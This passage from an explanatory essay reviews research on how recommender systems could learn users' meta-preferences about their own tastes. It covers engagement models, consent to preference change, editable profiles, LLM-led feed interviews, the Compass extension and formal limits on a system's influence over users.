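Owen watches ten videos a visit in both the second and third rows, but he gets four times as much out of them in the second. The platform can't tell from the length of his visits which change it has made. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if engineers can vary only the moreishness, the setting that keeps people watching longest gives those people a net value of zero. The engineers would see engagement climb steadily until Owen suddenly quit.

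Some moreishness may be worth having if the videos that are hardest to stop watching are also better. For example, if *v* rose steadily from 3 to 4 as *p* went from 0 to 1, the best *p* for Owen would be about 0.55.

The model assumes that the forward-looking self's preferences are the real ones, which some people would dispute. It is also a model of self-control. Owen wants to watch fewer videos, but he need not have any opinion about his taste for them, and nothing he watches changes what he will like later. So behaviour is poor evidence even of how much he wants to watch, which is a simpler question than what his meta-preferences are.

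A survey could answer that simpler question. Suppose Owen says he wants to watch five videos a night, and the app records ten. The gap of five equals *p*/(1 − *p*), so *p* is about 0.83, and the engineers know which row of the table applies. They could also ask users how satisfied they are after each visit. If satisfaction rises with visit length and then falls, the videos are probably good but too moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising unwanted viewing, because a user who never opens the app has no unwanted viewing.

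### Asking before the change

If a recommender could predict how an item would change a user's preferences, it could first ask her whether she was comfortable with the change. Ashton and Franklin call this *preference-change consent*. They compare it with film classification, which warns people about a film's content so they can avoid what they would react badly to.

Asking users for consent would deal well with some of the hardest cases. The original Bob would refuse the conspiracy videos, and Diana might accept the nudges to exercise. Ruth's service would have got permission if it had asked.

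But film classifiers only have to say what is in a film, while a recommender would have to predict its effect on a particular person. That effect usually comes from a long series of items. No single record gave Ruth her love of jazz, and a warning before each of 180 records would have been tiresome. The service could instead tell her once that most people who try a jazz record a day come to love jazz, and ask whether she would like to do the same. Even then, the prediction could be badly wrong. When Carroll and colleagues tested their method for predicting preference shifts on simulated users, it gave the worst recommender about twice the score it should have.

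The answer also depends on how the platform words the question. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told its mortality rate, although the two figures were equivalent. Ruth might agree to "discover jazz" and refuse "music that costs us less", although both would accurately describe the same playlist, and the company would choose which wording to use. Standard wording from an outside body might help, as it does for films.

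### Showing people their profiles

Ashton and Franklin also suggest telling users what preferences the system has inferred, with examples of what they watched. If the system has inferred a taste for 1970s musicals, the user can say whether that is right. If it isn't, the system can treat the musicals they watched as an anomaly instead of a drastic change in their preferences.

They describe this as a way to elicit meta-preferences, but whether it works depends on the question. If the system asked a woman who had watched three musicals with her visiting aunt whether she likes musicals, she would say no, which would correct a mistake about her first-order taste. A man whose guilty pleasure is celebrity feuds would say that he likes them, and the system would go on showing them to him. To learn his meta-preference, it would have to ask whether he is glad that he likes them.

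*Tasteply* (Choi and Lee, 2026) presents a prototype that shows users their profiles as a map. Users group posts they have liked into interests, place these on the map, and move a cursor between them to change what their feed shows. Five researchers in human-computer interaction tried it for 15 minutes each and then gave interviews. One recalled that briefly looking at a niche interest had made it keep reappearing in unrelated sessions, and liked being able to limit it to occasional appearances. This is a preference about the feed, but it is fairly close to a view about how large a part an interest should play in one's life.

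Other systems describe each user in ordinary sentences, which the user can edit. Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) tested in *SteerEval* whether recommendations respond to such edits. They had a language model write profiles from the film ratings of ten MovieLens users, then added a sentence asking for more or less of one of 19 genres or 75 subjects of content warnings, such as the death of a dog. For each of the 940 combinations of user and request, the system ranked 100 films, half of which had that genre or subject.

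The measure was the probability that a film with the feature would rank above one without it, which is 0.5 if the order is random. On average, asking for more of a feature raised this probability by 0.048, and asking for less lowered it by 0.027. The average effect was in the requested direction for 89 of the 94 features when users asked for more, and for 76 when they asked for less.

These effects were small, and they were weakest for requests about content warnings, which people might care about most. Requests about genres had three to four times as much effect. Asking to avoid films in which the dog dies changed the measure by only 0.001. The main reason seems to be that the language model, a small one from 2024, lacked information about what the films contained. When the researchers added that information to the film descriptions, requests to avoid the subjects of content warnings became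 about ten times as effective.

With one common ranking method, asking for less of something produced more of it. The method compares the profile with each film's description and puts the closest matches first, so *any* mention of a subject moves films about it up the ranking. A man who wrote that he was trying to give up celebrity feuds might therefore see more of them.

The study had no live users, so it shows whether a system can obey a request but not what people would ask for. Zhou and colleagues say their tests don't cover a request that the system not encourage the user to watch more than two films a week. That request is much closer to what Owen wants than one for fewer war films.

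### An interview about the feed

People may not know what to write in a profile, so Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, had a language model interview them. The interview covers the feed's purpose, then its topics, and then the qualities posts should have, such as tone. For example, the model asked someone who wanted news about "my community" which region they meant.

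In the main experiment, 400 participants first described a feed in their own words. About half then took the interview, and the rest wrote a second description using a list of things to consider. The system used each description to rank posts from the social network Bluesky. Participants then compared the top 20 posts from each of their two feeds, which were unlabeled.

Among those who took the interview, 48% preferred the feed it produced, 29% preferred the feed from their own first description, and 23% had no preference. The written list made no significant difference. In an earlier pilot with 102 participants, the interview did much less well, with 40% preferring its feed and 38% preferring the original. One person in the pilot had asked for positive posts to help her enjoy life, but the interview turned to fashion, and she preferred her original feed because it was more positive. Popowski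 and colleagues then improved the system, partly to stop it collecting details that people didn't care about.

Some evidence suggests that the interview changed people's preferences as well as finding them out. Participants often adopted the interviewer's suggestions, sometimes by copying and pasting them. Those who took the interview also rated the posts in their *original* feed lower than the other group rated theirs. Perhaps the interview had made them more particular about what they wanted, in which case trying to measure their preferences shifted those preferences slightly in less than an hour.

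The study measured what content people said they wanted and how satisfied they were with the result immediately afterwards. Some of the questions about purpose invited people to say how they wanted to feel, which is a step towards asking how they want a feed to affect them, but nobody had to say whether they approved of their own tastes. A single session also can't show whether people would still want the same feed a month later. Popowski and colleagues worry that people with full control might choose only "candy" and refuse their "vegetables". People may also ask for "vegetables" because someone is interviewing them, and then ignore that content when it appears in their feed.

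### Questions while scrolling

All of these methods need users to do something, and most users don't. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) note in *Compass* that people tend to overlook or forget their feed settings, and that only a small fraction of users build their own feeds on platforms that allow it. Their browser extension for YouTube's short videos therefore asks users questions during normal use.

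If someone watches several video game clips and then presses "dislike" on the next one, Compass suggests adding video games to a list of things to avoid. It also summarises what the user has been watching and occasionally asks whether a particular video is the kind of thing they meant.

It then changes the feed in three ways. It removes videos that match the "avoid" list. When less than 6% of the feed over 48 hours matches something she asked to see more of, it searches for such videos in a background tab, and plays and likes them there. This fake activity is meant to get YouTube's algorithm to recommend more of what she asked for. If that doesn't work, it inserts suitable videos itself.

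Barua and colleagues tested Compass on 15 people, mostly recruited through personal contacts, who used it for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Eight had the full system, and the other seven had a version with a settings page but no questions during scrolling.

| Average per person | Full system | Settings page only |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to an existing preference | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of feed matching "see more" requests | 49.3% | 20.3% |
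| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

The seven people with only a settings page changed an existing preference only once in total. One of them forgot that the system was there, describing it as "out of sight, out of mind". The two versions didn't differ significantly in how well they kept out unwanted videos, probably because both removed them automatically. People with the full system felt more in control of their feeds. They also rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but those differences weren't significant in such a small group.

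Compass is meant to find out people's *reflective preferences*, which Barua and colleagues describe as those that emerge when people consider their goals, their values, and how they want feeds to shape their time and attention. Of these tests with real people, this one comes closest to meta-preferences. But participants mostly named topics, such as New York restaurants, the history of the Beatles or football's Champions League. They rarely mentioned the pace of their feeds or their own compulsive use. Barua and colleagues think that questions asked during scrolling tend to direct people's attention to whatever is on the screen.

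The watch-time figures fit this. The requested videos made up about half of the feed but more than half of the watch time, so people seem to have enjoyed what they asked for. This would be encouraging if they had asked for tastes they didn't yet have, but most people who ask for more about restaurants already like restaurants.

### Serving a taste someone doesn't have yet

Someone who hates mushrooms but wishes he liked them is a harder case. A Radboud University thesis, *What do you want to want?* (2022), addresses such cases by simulating users who have goals for how their preferences should change. The simulated users give the recommender corrective feedback, which it uses to adjust its estimate of their preferences.

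A simple version of the idea, with an invented formula, shows what this involves:

score = (1 − *w*) × present taste + *w* × wanted taste

Suppose the man's present taste for mushroom risotto is 0.1 and the taste he wants is 0.9, while tomato pasta gets 0.6 for both. The risotto ranks first only if *w* is above 0.625. The recipe app then puts a dish he dislikes above one he likes, and he may well skip it or delete the app. With a lower *w*, he enjoys his dinners but may never learn to like mushrooms. He might accept one risotto a week, but the app can't work that out from his present and desired tastes alone.

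In the Radboud simulation, the mechanism moved users' preferences in the direction they wanted. The recommendations became less accurate, as expected when a system shows people things they don't yet like. Users' recommendations and preferences also became much more alike. It isn't clear how far this would happen with real people, but it might if many of them want to acquire the same few admirable tastes, such as an interest in serious news.

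The thesis is the only one of these studies to represent meta-preferences explicitly, but it gave them to simulated users and so didn't have to find them out. Nadia could answer several different questions about true crime, and the existing tests cover them very unevenly:

| Attitude | A question for Nadia | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| First-order preference | Would you like more crime videos? | Popowski and colleagues; Barua and colleagues |
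| Meta-preference | Are you glad that you enjoy them? | None of these studies asked |
| Conative preference | Would you like to enjoy them next year? | *What do you want to want?*, with simulated users |
| Preference-change preference | May we show you things that will probably change how much you enjoy them? | None of these studies asked |

The missing questions aren't difficult to write. A researcher could add them to an experiment like the one on Bluesky feeds, then survey the participants again six months later to see whether their first answers predict which changes they are glad of.

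### What a platform could lose, and what it could learn

A platform may not want the answers. In Owen's table, a company that earns money from each video earns the most when Owen watches 15 videos a visit, which is when he gains nothing. A company that charges a subscription can't charge him more than the app is worth to him, so it earns more with videos that aren't moreish. Acting on a survey that revealed moreish videos would therefore raise the subscription company's revenue and lower the other company's, unless the other company was about to lose him altogether.

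Users can sometimes act without the platform's help, as Compass did without YouTube's cooperation. But Compass depends on how the site loads videos in advance, which YouTube could presumably change. It also runs only on desktop computers, while people watch most short videos on their phones.

Information about meta-preferences could also help a company manipulate people, because a list of someone's guilty pleasures shows what she finds hard to resist. If Nadia's service knows that she feels bad about enjoying stories about real murders, it can remove them, or it can try to make her feel less guilty about them.

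Software on the user's own device could protect her answers by storing her list of guilty pleasures and filtering the feed there, so that the platform never sees the list. The platform could still learn a good deal from what she stopped watching. Compass sent its text to another company's language models, so its users had to trust that company as well.

### Turning meta-preferences into limits

Kanwal and Tran take a different approach, which they call *Constructive Alignment*. The system estimates a person's well-being and tries to increase it, but only within limits on how it may change her. They call these limits meta-preferences, and they give formulas for four of the five. The first three are:

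- *Inner coherence*: *D*₀ + γ*D*₁ + … + γᵀ*D*_T ≤ ε₁
- *Reflective endorsement*: *D*ʳ(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε₂
- *Bounded influence*: Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ *B*, and Δₜ ≤ δ at every time *t*

As before, *D*ₜ is the conflict between a person's layers of preference at time *t*, γ is the weight on later conflict, and Δₜ is her distance from the baseline. In the second formula, τ is everything that happened up to time *T*, and θ_T is her preferences at *T*. *D*ʳ is high if, looking back with those preferences, she would rather some readily available part of τ had gone differently. The numbers ε₁, ε₂, *B* and δ are thresholds.

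To apply the first limit to Owen, suppose that at midnight his short-term wants alone would lead him to watch another video 90% of the time, and his goals alone would lead him to do so 20% of the time. Kanwal and Tran suggest that one way to measure this conflict is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, which ranges from 0 to 1. Here it is about 0.40. If every night is the same and γ is 1, the total after thirty nights is about 12. The app could carry on if its limit were 15, but with a limit of 10 it would have to behave differently, for example by stopping at midnight.

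The app would violate the second limit if Owen looked back after a month and wished he had gone to bed, but Alice's assistant wouldn't, because by the end she is content with her fast food.

Kanwal and Tran say that the second part of the third limit should prevent sudden changes. As written, however, δ limits how far a person may be from her baseline at any moment, not how quickly she got there. If δ is 0.3, a system could move Ruth 0.3 from her baseline in one evening and still comply. A limit on speed would have to restrict the change in Δ from one step to the next.

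The remaining two constraints are *epistemic integrity* and *empowerment under uncertainty*. Epistemic integrity forbids a system from adding to the factual errors behind a person's preferences. For each belief that shapes those preferences, the formula is E[error at *t* + 1] ≤ error at *t*, where E means the expected value. This would rule out Bob's conspiracy videos even after he has come to love them. Empowerment under uncertainty requires a system to keep more of a person's options open the less sure it is of what she wants. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for this second constraint.

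### Whose preferences the thresholds are

Kanwal and Tran take the term "meta-preferences" from Franklin and colleagues, but a limit of 10 on Owen's inner conflict is a preference about his own preferences only if Owen chose it. If an engineer chose it, it reflects the engineer's view of how much conflict Owen should have to put up with.

The engineer also makes less visible choices, such as how to measure conflict and which baseline to use. If the app measured Owen's conflict by the difference between 90% and 20%, each night would count as 0.7, and the thirty nights would come to 21 instead of 12. An app with a limit of 15 would then fail the test instead of passing it. For the baseline, Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison for educational software. Software that gives a child a love of maths may have had no unusual influence compared with a good tutor,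 but may have used up its whole budget compared with no lessons.

Kanwal and Tran leave the thresholds, measures and baseline unspecified, and say that each choice involves normative commitments. They also accept that limiting departures from a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's preferences are already on a harmful course, as in addiction. An app that helps someone stop gambling might need a much larger budget for influence than one that sells shoes.

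The limits could become real meta-preferences if each person set her own. The twins who watched the same fashion videos would probably choose differently. Ines wanted to care more about clothes and could set a large budget, while Paula wanted to live on less and could set a small one. A single *B* for everyone would be too strict for Ines or too loose for Paula.

Few people would know what to enter in a box marked "*B*", so the app would have to ask in ordinary words, perhaps whether it may introduce them to new tastes, and which ones. The wording would affect their answers. Most people might never open the settings page, as the seven Compass users who had only that page suggest. For people who never open it, the company's default would set the limit on how far the app may change their tastes.
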